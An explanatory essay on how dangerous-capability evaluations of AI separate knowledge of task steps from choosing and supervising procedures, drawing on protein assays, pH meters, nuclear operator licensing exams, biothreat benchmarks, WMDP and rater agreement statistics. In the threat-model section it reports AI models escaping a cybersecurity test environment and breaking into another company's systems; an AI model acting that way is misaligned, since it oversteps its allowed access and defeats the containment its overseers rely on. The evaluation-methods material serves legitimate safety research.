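# Knowledge of task steps and higher-order judgement in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

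## What these evaluations measure and the levels of skilled work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern biology, chemistry or computer security. AI developers run them on their own models before release, while independent research groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run others. Test writers have borrowed a good deal from school and professional examinations, so the tests share a weakness with them, which is that a candidate may be able to recite the steps of a job without being able to do it.

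These evaluations measure what a model is able to do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as a model's potential to help an adversary progress towards misuse. This definition excludes actual harm, which also depends on how the model is deployed, what the user intends and whether the model's output is filtered. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, also distinguishes capability from propensity (what a model tends to do by default) and from control (whether safeguards hold when a model works against them).

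To find the limit of a capability, evaluators give the model tools, retrain it on related examples or take the best of many attempts. Grey and Segerie describe the result as an upper bound on what the model can do, but they concede that a test can prove only that an ability is present, never that it is absent. Evaluators therefore aim for an upper bound more than they achieve one, since a low score may only mean that they elicited the ability poorly.

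### From a score to a threshold

Before evaluators can use a score to make a decision, they need a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route, and what help they would need. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model eases, and the human and physical obstacles that would remain. The actor might be a novice, a trained expert, a state programme or the model itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

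Evaluators want to measure uplift, or how much better people do with an AI model than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. Uplift therefore depends on what the actor already has. For example, a model that can reproduce a textbook page gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers should derive the threshold from the threat model, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, quotes OpenAI's policy as doing this. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, evaluators first infer an ability from its test score. They then infer whether that ability would get a particular actor past a particular bottleneck, and judge whether the actor could then cause the harm, given everything else the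 actor lacks.

The first inference depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The second depends on what kind of help the actor lacks. More instructions won't help someone who already has good ones and still spoils every batch, whereas a team of experienced technicians may need one missing detail and no supervision. A test of recall is therefore relevant to the technicians but barely relevant to the other actor, however high the score. Even a well-matched test is only part of the evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises policymakers to supplement thresholds with other findings and to record who ran an evaluation, what access they had, and how they managed conflicts of interest.

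The tests come in four main formats:

- In a multiple-choice test the model picks from listed answers and software marks the choice.
- In an open-answer test the model writes a reply, and an expert or a second model awards points against a rubric, a list of what a good reply contains.
- In an agent task the model works through a job of many steps with tools such as a code terminal, and the evaluators check what it produced.
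- In a trial with people, researchers have some participants work with the model and others with ordinary tools, and compare how well they do.

The last format comes closest to measuring uplift directly, but the result still depends on which part of the work the participants attempt. CSIS reports two trials in biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, which tested mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a working laboratory, the researchers found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. Because the two trials set different tasks, comparing them is not enough to tell whether the participants in the laboratory lacked manual skill, judgement or something else.

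### Three levels of work

Task-level knowledge is knowing the steps of a procedure someone has already chosen and how to carry them out. Procedure selection is deciding which method or tool fits a goal and its circumstances when nobody has specified one. Supervisory judgement is checking work in progress, diagnosing failures, weighing results and deciding whether to continue, change or stop. Higher-order judgement covers both procedure selection and supervisory judgement.

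The levels are defined by what the candidate has to work out. A task-level question names the method and asks about some part of it. A selection question describes the goal and the circumstances, and the candidate has to find a method. A supervisory question gives evidence of how a piece of work is going, and the candidate has to decide what the evidence means and what to do about it. The word "level" is slightly misleading because it suggests that everyone starts at the bottom and works up. A laboratory head who stopped doing bench work twenty years ago, for example, may judge a doubtful result very well despite having forgotten the incubation times.

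### One measurement, three questions

Laboratories often need to know how much protein a liquid contains, and two common methods produce a colour change that technicians can measure with an instrument. In the bicinchoninic acid (BCA) assay, protein reduces copper ions by passing electrons to them, and the acid turns purple when it binds the reduced copper. In the Bradford assay, a dye called Coomassie blue changes colour when it binds to protein. In both assays, the technician also measures standards, which are solutions of known concentration, and uses the resulting curve to find the concentration of the unknown sample.

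The following question tests task-level knowledge: *A technician is using the BCA assay and has added the reagent to the standards and the samples. What comes next?* She incubates them all together, for the same time and at the same temperature, and then measures the colour. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the reagents, the results are accurate only if standards and samples develop side by side, because the reaction does not reach an end-point and its speed depends on temperature. A candidate can answer correctly without knowing any of this, by remembering the instruction sheet.

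*A sample contains a reducing agent and no detergent. How should the technician measure its protein?* This question tests procedure selection, because the technician must choose the method. A reducing agent acts on copper just as protein does, which spoils the ordinary BCA assay. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Total protein quantification methods* recommends dye-based assays such as Bradford for samples with reducing agents, and copper-based assays for samples with detergent. The answer is therefore Bradford, but it would be a copper-based assay if the sample contained a detergent instead of the reducing agent. If the sample contained both, neither standard method would work as it stands, and procedure selection would also involve deciding whether to remove something, dilute the sample or look for a variant of the assay that tolerates the mixture.

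*A technician runs six preparations of the same protein through the BCA assay. Five readings agree within a few per cent, and the sixth is twice as high. The standards lie on a smooth curve. Should the technician trust the sixth reading?* The technician should not trust it yet. The smooth curve is evidence that the reagent and the instrument worked, but it doesn't show what else was in the sixth tube. Any substance that reduces copper produces colour in this assay, whether or not protein is present, so the high reading could come from a mistake with the buffer or from twice as much protein.

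Looking up the buffer's ingredients in a list of tolerated amounts may not settle whether the buffer caused the doubled reading, because substances can interfere in combination, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Pierce™ Bradford Protein Assay Kit*. An easy check is to run the sixth sample's buffer with no protein in it and see whether it colours. Repeating all six samples by the Bradford method would also help: if the sixth still comes out double, the protein is probably there. Repeating only the sixth would be weaker evidence, since the two methods respond differently to the same protein and could disagree for that reason alone. Until one of these checks is done, the technician can set the sixth sample aside and carry on with the other five. Making these decisions, including which check is worth doing, is supervisory judgement.

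### Difficulty and tacit knowledge

The level of work a question tests is separate from its difficulty, although the three questions happen to run roughly from easy to hard. The exact incubation time for a rarely used variant of an assay is task-level knowledge, but most working biochemists would have to look it up. Deciding what to do about a reading far above the highest standard calls for supervisory judgement, even though any student who has run the assay a few times knows to dilute the sample and measure again. A test writer who takes "hard" to mean "higher-order" can easily end up with a test full of questions about obscure steps.

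The human order of difficulty is an even poorer guide for AI models. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ability inversion" in which models do well on tasks that people regard as advanced but are unreliable at elementary ones such as counting and simple symbol manipulation. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model which handles the sixth sample sensibly also knows the steps of the assay, and has to test each separately.

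Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into written instructions, and it can belong to any level. Drawing up a thick liquid with a pipette without leaving some behind is tacit knowledge at the task level. An experienced technician who prefers one assay for a certain kind of sample, but can't say why, is using tacit knowledge to select a procedure. If she senses that a colour looks wrong before the instrument has read it, that is tacit supervisory judgement. Plenty of higher-order judgement is entirely explicit, such as the rule about reducing agents, which is in a manufacturer's guide. A model's success on selection questions therefore does not show that it has tacit knowledge, and a written test at any level measures such knowledge only indirectly.

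### Older accounts of skilled work

The distinction between following a procedure and knowing what to do when it fails is much older than AI evaluation. Rasmussen described it for operators of industrial plants in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, happens without conscious attention, and the person cannot describe how they do it. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure in a familiar situation. The person may have learnt the rule from experience or from instructions such as a recipe, and can report it. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person sets an explicit goal, reasons from a mental model of how the system works, and tries out plans in thought or in practice. Rasmussen's label can mislead readers here, because "knowledge-based" behaviour is nearly the opposite of task-level knowledge.

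One of Rasmussen's examples resembles the sixth sample. An operator watches a flow meter. If he is only holding the needle at a set point, the reading is a *signal*. If the needle is away from zero while the valve is closed, the reading is a *sign*, which cues a rule to recalibrate the meter. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, he has to work out the physical cause, perhaps a leak, and the reading becomes a *symbol* that he reasons with. People find it hard to shift from treating a reading as a sign to treating it as a symbol. Rasmussen quotes the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who told Congress that during the accident they kept trying to determine which procedure applied, and one of them said of the procedure, "It has not been written, in fact."

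In this scheme, the question about the next step is rule-based. The question about the reducing agent is rule-based for a technician who has learnt which assay goes with which additive, and knowledge-based for one who has to work it out from the chemistry of copper. Dealing with the odd reading is rule-based at first ("repeat anything out of line") and becomes knowledge-based when the rule no longer helps. None of the three tests skill-based behaviour, which would require physical lab work.

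Rasmussen's categories depend on who is answering and what they have seen before. An evaluator can often find this out for a person, but usually not for an AI model, whose training text may well have included the manufacturer's guide. This is a practical reason to define the levels by what a question leaves open, because an evaluator can then classify the question before any person or model has tried to answer it.

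The other old account grew out of examinations. Benjamin Bloom, of the University of Chicago, wanted universities to be able to share test questions, and in 1956 he and his colleagues published a classification of what such questions test. A group led by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl revised it in 2001. Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) explains that the new version classifies each learning objective in two ways: by the kind of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural, or metacognitive, which is knowledge about thinking itself) and by what the student does with it (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate or create). The six processes run roughly from simple to complex, but the revisers allowed them to overlap. For example, explaining a system (understanding) can be more demanding than carrying out a routine (applying).

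Anderson and Krathwohl's *A Taxonomy for Learning, Teaching, and Assessing* (2001) already separates task-level knowledge from procedure selection by dividing "apply" into executing and implementing. Students execute when they do an exercise whose proper procedure they already know, and implement when they face a problem and must first find a procedure. Anderson and Krathwohl also list the criteria for when to use a procedure as a separate type of knowledge, and remark that knowing the criteria is simpler than using the procedure well.

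Supervisory judgement falls under several categories of the taxonomy. Noticing that the sixth reading does not fit is checking, which is part of "evaluate". Working out what went wrong is explaining, which is part of "understand". The book's example of explaining is a bicycle pump that delivers no air. Designing the control run is planning, which is part of "create".

| Question | Level | Rasmussen | Revised Bloom taxonomy |
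|---|---|---|---|
| Next step of the BCA assay | Task-level knowledge | Rule-based | Remember procedural knowledge; executing, if the candidate does the work |
| Method for a sample with a reducing agent | Procedure selection | Rule-based or knowledge-based, depending on experience | Implementing; critiquing, if the candidate compares two named methods |
| Whether to trust the odd reading | Supervisory judgement | Rule-based at first, then knowledge-based | Checking, explaining and planning |

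For decades teachers have used the taxonomy to audit their tests, and Krathwohl reports that the audits almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognising and recalling information. AI researchers have begun to find the same emphasis in their field. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which existing datasets for language models cluster around remembering and understanding. Even work that builds on Bloom can stop short of the upper categories. In *Re-TASK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the taxonomy to break down what a language model needs for a task, and they argue that a model often has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. But they single out only recalling, understanding and applying, with no separate place for evaluating, and they set aside metacognitive knowledge as beyond the scope of language models.

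## Rules for deciding which level a question tests

To find out how much of a test is recall, someone has to label each question, and two careful people can easily label the same question differently. Nuclear regulators in the United States face a similar problem when they prepare licensing exams for control-room operators and the senior operators who direct them. For each question, they have to decide whether it suits both grades or only the senior one.

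### Operators and senior operators

The eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (2026), the online text of the federal regulation, defines an operator as a person with a licence to manipulate a reactor's controls. A senior operator may also direct the licensed work of operators. Section 55.41 lists 14 topics for the operators' written examination. Most of them concern the plant itself, such as reactor theory, cooling, instruments and safety systems, but one is the plant's operating procedures. Under section 55.43, senior operators face the same 14 topics and seven more:

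- conditions in the plant's licence
- operating limits and the reasons for them
- how to get authority for changes to the plant
- radiation hazards
- loading and altering the core
- handling fuel
- "assessment of facility conditions and selection of appropriate procedures"

Operators therefore have to know the procedures, and senior operators also have to know which one to use.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the system, and the regulation requires it to follow its own manual, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, 2021). Operators answer 75 questions. Senior operators answer another 25, which the manual calls "SRO-only" (for senior reactor operator). All the questions are multiple-choice with four options.

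| Candidate | Questions | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 75 | 80%, or 60 correct |
| Senior operator sitting both parts | 75 + 25 | 80% overall, or 80 correct, with at least 70% on the senior-only part, or 18 of the 25 |
| Senior operator sitting only the senior part, for example to upgrade a licence | 25 | 80%, or 20 correct |

The senior-only part has its own pass mark, so a candidate who gets all 75 operator questions and 17 of the 25 senior-only questions right fails despite an overall mark of 92%. A single average would not show that the candidate was weak on the senior-only questions.

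The pass mark is only useful if the 25 questions really do require more than an operator's knowledge. For questions about selecting procedures, the NRC gives examiners a flowchart. They ask whether a candidate could answer the question *solely* by knowing any of the following:

1. how the plant's systems work, including where components are and how fluids flow between them
2. the immediate actions in a procedure
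3. the conditions for starting a procedure for abnormal events, or the plant readings that call for one of the major emergency procedures
4. a procedure's purpose, its overall sequence of events or its general strategy

If any of these would be enough, it is an operator question. If none would, it is a senior-only question if the candidate has to assess the state of the plant and then prescribe a procedure or part of one. It is also senior-only if the candidate must know when to bring in an attachment, where an emergency procedure branches into another, or how the administrative procedures rank and coordinate the rest. A question that meets none of these conditions "might not be linked" to the regulation's item on selecting procedures, and the examiner has to justify it in some other way or drop it.

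The word "solely" in the flowchart means that the examiner must look for the least knowledge that would be enough to answer a question, regardless of how the question looks. A question that ends "Which procedure should the crew use?" looks like procedure selection, but it is an operator question if the readings in it match a starting condition that every operator has to know.

In one of the manual's examples, about operating limits, one plant's rule requires staff to stop moving irradiated fuel immediately if the water in the spent fuel pool falls outside its limits. If an assembly is halfway through a move when this happens, staff should finish the move and then stop, because under the published reasons for the rule, staff may still move an assembly to a safe position. A candidate who has memorised only the rule gets this wrong. Although the answer is in print, the NRC gives it as an example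 of senior-only knowledge because it goes beyond what the examiners expect of operators.

An AI evaluator can use the NRC's method but not its labels, because the labels separate two jobs and the supervisor's job includes plenty of routine. Reporting requirements and the paperwork for a temporary modification are senior-only topics, but a question on the steps of either would usually test task-level knowledge by the definitions used for AI evaluations. The NRC also knows roughly what every operator has learnt, whereas nobody has a list of what a language model has learnt.

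The NRC distinguishes a question's licence level from its cognitive level and its difficulty, which test writers often confuse with it. The NRC rates cognitive level on a three-level version of Bloom's taxonomy, with knowledge of procedural steps at the bottom. Between 50 and 60% of the operator questions must be above the bottom level, as must at least 13 of the 25 senior-only questions, so up to 12 senior-only questions may test simple memory. For difficulty, test writers aim for questions that 70 to 90% of candidates will get right, whichever licence they are applying for, and the NRC advises them not to be "overly preoccupied with difficulty" while writing.

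Plant owners may write the examinations themselves, and the NRC approves them in advance. If someone shows after the examination that a question tested the wrong licence level, the NRC will consider changing or deleting it. The NRC won't do this for a question later found to test minutiae if both sides had agreed beforehand that it didn't. When two or more senior-only questions are removed during grading, the NRC has to check that the rest still cover the required topics.

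### How AI evaluators sort their questions

Designers of dangerous-capability evaluations also sort their questions, but usually by the stage of an attack at which each would arise. A detailed example is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which two American research companies described in three papers in December 2025. Its pilot version covers only bacterial threats. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) sets out a hierarchy of nine categories, divided into 27 elements and then 117 tasks. Ten biosecurity experts helped draw up all three layers.

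Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote "queries", which are questions that an adversary might ask while trying to complete a task. The framework's designers wanted the non-experts because novices ask for different things than trained biologists do. At least three people worked on each task, and the whole group produced 2,991 queries. The researchers removed queries that were unintelligible, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general, and merged those with the same meaning. They also set aside some that were specific enough to use later as finished prompts. That left 1,361 queries, or about 12 for each task.

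A "task" in this framework is any activity that contributes to the adversary's goal. Many tasks are decisions, so the benchmark's 117 tasks do not all test task-level knowledge. Three of the nine categories consist largely of choices made before any practical work. By the paper's count, these three hold 30 of the tasks and 405 of the 1,361 queries. Tasks in the other categories include choosing between methods and checking finished work.

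The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a query can belong to a task that involves a decision and still ask only for a definition. In one of the published pairs, the task is to identify requirements, but the sample query asks how two technical measures differ. An evaluator therefore has to label the level of each question rather than infer it from the task.

Ackerman and colleagues had experts label each task as essential or preferred, as general or dependent on circumstances, and as technical, operational or a mixture. The experts also estimated how much an AI model might help with each task. None of these labels gives a task's level, not even the division into technical and operational, because tasks of either kind can be routine or need fine judgement.

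The next stage, described in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, turned queries into prompts. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) began with more than 7,000 candidates and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, checking whether each prompt could reveal uplift, and applying general quality control. The uplift check probably removes many prompts that test easy recall, but it would keep those that test recall of obscure facts, so passing it does not indicate that a prompt tests judgement.

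For the pilot, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, put the 1,010 prompts to one open-source model, which they do not name, and ended with 942 prompts and answers to assess. Fifteen experts each received between 200 and 400 of them, which works out at roughly three to six experts per answer. They rated each answer on five scales:

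- accuracy
- completeness
- novelty
- how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it
- how hazardous it would be if anyone could read it

The five scales describe the answer but don't classify the question. This matters when the question calls for a choice. Completeness, for instance, means completeness for carrying out the task, so an answer might give every step of a method that is wrong for the circumstances. An expert could mark it down for accuracy, but the low mark would look the same as one for a wrong temperature or a misspelt reagent.

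*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, follows a similar plan. Its designers favour tasks that match individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. This is a sensible way to find the bottleneck that a model might ease, but it does not show whether the model would do so by supplying instructions or by exercising judgement.

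Ackerman and colleagues give an argument for sorting questions into groups that also applies to levels. They imagine two models answering 100 questions, in ten groups of ten. One model gets 40 right, four in each group. The other gets 50 right, answering every question correctly in five groups and none in the other five. The second model has the higher total, but it is unclear which is more dangerous without knowing what the groups measure. If the groups were levels, a model with 50 correct answers about steps and none about what to do when the steps fail could be less useful to a novice than a model with 40 spread across both. Labelling levels would require few changes to the framework, because it already links every prompt to a query and a task, and the level could be added to the same record.

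### A sorting rule

Evaluators can classify most questions by asking three things.

1. *Is the procedure named?* It is named if the question, or anything printed with it, has already settled which method the candidate is to use.
2. *Are the facts of the case needed?* The rater covers up the details of the sample, the readings and the history. If the right answer would be the same whatever they were, the candidate doesn't need them.
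3. *Could a memorised sentence answer it?* The rater looks for a line in a manual, textbook or instruction sheet that gives the answer once the candidate has matched it to the case.

The NRC's manual contains rules similar to all three. For closed-book questions about a particular procedure, the NRC advises citing the procedure by number and title, which a question writer can't do when the candidate is supposed to find it. To detect questions that are only sets of true-or-false statements, examiners check whether a candidate could answer from the options without reading the situation. The NRC also warns against copying sentences from training material, because candidates who remember the wording can answer without understanding it.

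The answers about naming and facts are enough to determine the level.

| Is the procedure named? | Are the facts needed? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Task-level knowledge |
| No | No | Task-level knowledge: the candidate recalls something about a method but selects nothing |
| No | Yes | Procedure selection |
| Yes | Yes | Supervisory judgement |

A question that a candidate could answer correctly by recalling a memorised sentence keeps its level but gets the mark "printed". For example, of the three protein-measurement questions described earlier, the one about the reducing agent still tests procedure selection, but it gets the mark because the manufacturer publishes the answer.

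The NRC would demote many such questions to operator level, and a stricter rule for AI could do the same. The argument for demotion is that a benchmark should measure the abilities its labels name, and a model that has read the manual can answer a printed question correctly without using judgement. But a novice who asks a model which method to use benefits from a correct answer wherever the model got it. If evaluators filed that question under task-level knowledge, they would underestimate how much the model can help with selection. Keeping the level and adding the mark preserves both pieces of information and lets evaluators report scores on printed and unprinted questions separately. If the questions are otherwise of similar difficulty, a large gap between the two scores would suggest that the model is recalling answers.

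### Borderline questions

Some questions about using a pH meter, which measures acidity, are hard to classify. A technician calibrates the meter in buffers, which are liquids of known acidity, and the meter displays a "slope", the electrode's response as a percentage of the ideal. Suppose the manual's rule is to reject any calibration with a slope below 90%.

| Question | Procedure named? | Facts needed? | Printed? | Level |
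|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a long account of a busy day in the laboratory: what should the technician do to the electrode between samples? | Yes | No | Yes | Task-level knowledge |
| The electrode gives 56.2 millivolts per pH unit, and the ideal is 59.2. What is the slope? | Yes | Only as numbers | Yes, as a formula | Task-level knowledge |
| Why calibrate with two buffers and not one? | Yes | No | Yes | Task-level knowledge |
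| The sample is too small to cover the electrode. How should the technician measure its pH? | No | Yes | Probably | Procedure selection |
| The slope is 85%. Should the technician use the meter? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supervisory judgement |
| The slope is 96%, but the same buffer read 7.0 at nine o'clock and 7.4 at ten. What should happen to the morning's results? | Yes | Yes | No | Supervisory judgement |

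The busy day in the electrode question is meant to mislead the rater. Test writers like to put a plain question inside a story because it looks more like real work, and a rater who goes by appearances will classify it as a test of judgement. Without the story, the question tests only whether someone knows to rinse the electrode.

Nobody can do the slope calculation (56.2 divided by 59.2) without its figures, but different figures would change only the number in the answer (here about 95%), never what the technician does. The rule should therefore count facts as needed only when other plausible facts would lead to a different action or a different verdict on the work.

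The question about two buffers requires understanding, and the NRC might well rank it above simple memory. But it still tests task-level knowledge, because the person answering has no choice to make and no work in progress to assess. Someone can understand a procedure thoroughly and still be poor at noticing when it has gone wrong.

In the example of the 85% slope, the answer to the judgement is in the manual. The technician has to look at a reading and decide whether to continue, which is supervisory judgement by definition, but anyone who remembers one line of the manual can do it. What the evaluator should conclude from a right answer depends partly on what the candidate can consult. The NRC does not accept questions of pure recall in examinations where candidates may consult references, because candidates can simply look up the answers. A model with web search is in much the same position.

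An evaluator can often change the facts of such a question so that its answer is less directly available in print. In the last question in the table, the calibration passes and no line in the manual covers the case, but the meter cannot have been right at both nine and ten. The technician has to work out when the readings began to drift, which samples she measured after that, and whether an error of a few tenths matters for the samples' intended use. The NRC has a similar rule that lets a question writer reuse an old question by changing the conditions so that a previously wrong option becomes the right one. A candidate who has memorised the old answer then gets the new question wrong, and so does a model that has seen the old question in its training text.

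A multiple-choice selection question lists several procedures by name in its options. The correct procedure still counts as unnamed if the options leave a real choice open, but the author has in effect named it if the other options are all absurd.

Some questions have two parts, such as "What has gone wrong, and what is the next step in the repair procedure?" The cleanest solution is to label and score each part separately. The NRC tells its authors to test both parts of a two-part topic if they can, and otherwise to keep only the part that needs the higher cognitive level.

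In an open-answer test, the scoring may matter more than the wording of the prompt. A prompt could call for a choice of method, but if its rubric gives one point for the choice and nine for listing the method's steps, most of the score would measure task-level knowledge. Where there is a rubric, raters should therefore apply the three questions to each line that earns points. The bacterial benchmark has no model answers, and Ackerman and colleagues rely on experts' ratings instead, so raters would have to write down what a good answer to each prompt must get right before they could label the prompt's level.

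### Agreement between raters

Even with a written rule, the labels depend on the rater's opinion. The usual check is to have two people label the same questions independently and compare the results. Suppose two raters sort 100 questions as follows.

| | Rater B: task-level | Rater B: selection | Rater B: supervisory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: task-level | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Rater A: selection | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
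| Rater A: supervisory | 6 | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on the questions along the diagonal, which come to 50 + 12 + 11 = 73, or 73%. Some of this agreement is luck. Each rater labels 60% of the questions "task-level", 20% "selection" and 20% "supervisory". If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "task-level" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions, on "selection" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and on "supervisory" for another 4%, which adds up to 44%.

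Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = (0.73 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These two raters covered about half of the distance.

The correction matters most when one label dominates, as task-level knowledge probably does in many benchmarks. If two other raters each labelled 90 out of 100 questions task-level and 10 higher-order, entirely at random, they would agree by chance on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. That is higher than the careful pair's agreement, but their kappa would be zero. Readers therefore learn very little from "82% agreement" in a benchmark paper unless it also gives the proportion of questions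 with each label.

The table also shows that 20 of the careful pair's 27 disagreements are about whether a question is task-level, and seven are about whether it tests selection or supervision. If they merge the two upper levels into higher-order judgement, they agree on 80 questions, chance agreement becomes 52%, and kappa rises to (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58. The improvement is small, so merging the levels would not solve their problem. They would do better to review the 20 questions and find which part of the rule they are reading differently. On questions like those about the pH meter, they probably disagree about whether the facts are needed.

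How high kappa must be depends on how the evaluator will use the labels. A kappa of 0.52 may be enough to say roughly that most of a test is task-level. It is a poor basis for a separate score on supervisory judgement, because Rater B would exclude nine of the 20 questions that Rater A would include. A model's score could change by many points depending on whose labels the evaluator used.

Kappa depends on the mix of questions, so values from different benchmarks are hard to compare. This form handles only two raters, and larger panels need a related statistic. Its main weakness is that it measures agreement rather than correctness. If the same plausible story misleads both raters, they could both decide that a question about rinsing an electrode tests judgement. It therefore helps if at least one rater had no part in writing the questions. The NRC has similarly found that question writers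 tend to underestimate the difficulty of questions in their own speciality, and it expects a reviewer's estimate to be more accurate. Raters should also finish their labels before they see any model's scores, or they may label a question "judgement" because the models got it wrong.

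## Testing knowledge of task steps

To test task-level knowledge, an evaluator names a procedure and has the model recall a fact about it or write out its steps. "Write instructions for the BCA assay" tests knowledge of the steps, whereas "Write instructions for measuring the protein in this sample" also tests whether the model picks an assay that suits the sample. A model can fail the second prompt by choosing the wrong assay, even if it knows every step of the right one. A prompt that tests only knowledge of the steps has to specify the method and leave out any readings or history that would require the model to judge the work.

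### Multiple choice and the WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues presented it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a public alternative to the private tests that developers were running on their models. The set has 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on computer security.

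A public test can't ask about the most dangerous knowledge, because the questions would help an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge they expected to accompany it, which is why the test's name includes the word "proxy". Some questions cover *precursors*, which lead up to the sensitive topic. Others cover *neighbours*, which are similar topics just short of the sensitive one, or *components*, which are single parts of it.

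Suppose a bakery wanted to test whether a model knew its secret sourdough recipe without revealing the recipe. It could ask how to keep a starter alive (a precursor), how to make a rival's published loaf (a neighbour) and how steam affects a crust (a component). A model that failed all of these would probably not know the secret recipe, but passing wouldn't show that it did, because it might just know a lot about bread.

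Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions from threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues also wanted a benchmark for unlearning, or training a model to lose selected knowledge while keeping the rest. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) suggest that the unlearning goal may be why many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. Under the sorting rule, a quiz question that presents no case to assess tests task-level knowledge. Some of the security questions are harder to classify because they require reasoning about code or knowing what various tools are good for. Evaluators would need to label these one by one before treating a WMDP score as purely task-level.

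The score is the percentage correct. With four options, guessing alone gets about 25%. If a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the others, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and so

*k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75.

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. This estimate is rough, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will guess right half the time.

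Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that models had largely saturated WMDP, with the best scores so close to the maximum that the test could barely separate strong models. On most of the public biology benchmarks they reviewed, models had scored below human experts in early 2023 but had since clearly passed them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which publishes a dashboard of its own test results, also finds that frontier models have overtaken its expert baselines. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Developers still use WMDP. For example, xAI gave it a section in the model card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026.

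### Instructions graded against a rubric

A multiple-choice test only requires a model to recognise the right answer, whereas writing a protocol requires it to produce every step itself. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models with knowledge questions and requests for stepwise instructions for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024) scored highest. Persaud and colleagues concluded that a language model can provide relevant instructions when asked for the steps of a common procedure. This finding concerns task-level knowledge, because the request already specified the technique.

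*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a later RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), describes the question set as 48 prompts, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. Graders give one point for each criterion the response meets, with no partial credit. RAND keeps the prompts and criteria private because they are sensitive, so outside raters can't check which level each criterion tests. Dev and colleagues say the scoring guides focus on conceptual accuracy, experimental design and clarity of explanation, so some of the criteria on experimental design may reward higher-order judgement.

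A harmless rubric of the same kind might go with the prompt *Write instructions for calibrating a pH meter with two buffers.* A response earns one point for each of these items:

1. rinse the electrode before each buffer
2. wait for the reading to settle
3. confirm the buffer's value on the meter
4. use buffers on either side of the pH expected in the samples
5. check the slope against the manual's limit

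All five lines test task-level knowledge. A model earns the point on the last line by writing "check the slope", without having to decide what to do about a slope of 85%. The fourth line would test selection if the prompt described the samples and left the model to choose the buffers.

Suppose a response tells the technician to confirm the value before waiting for the reading to settle. The calibration would be unreliable, but the response would still get five out of five because it includes both items. It would also keep full marks if it added a sixth step that ruined the electrode, because no line deducts points. And since every line is worth the same, leaving out the wait loses no more points than leaving out the slope check.

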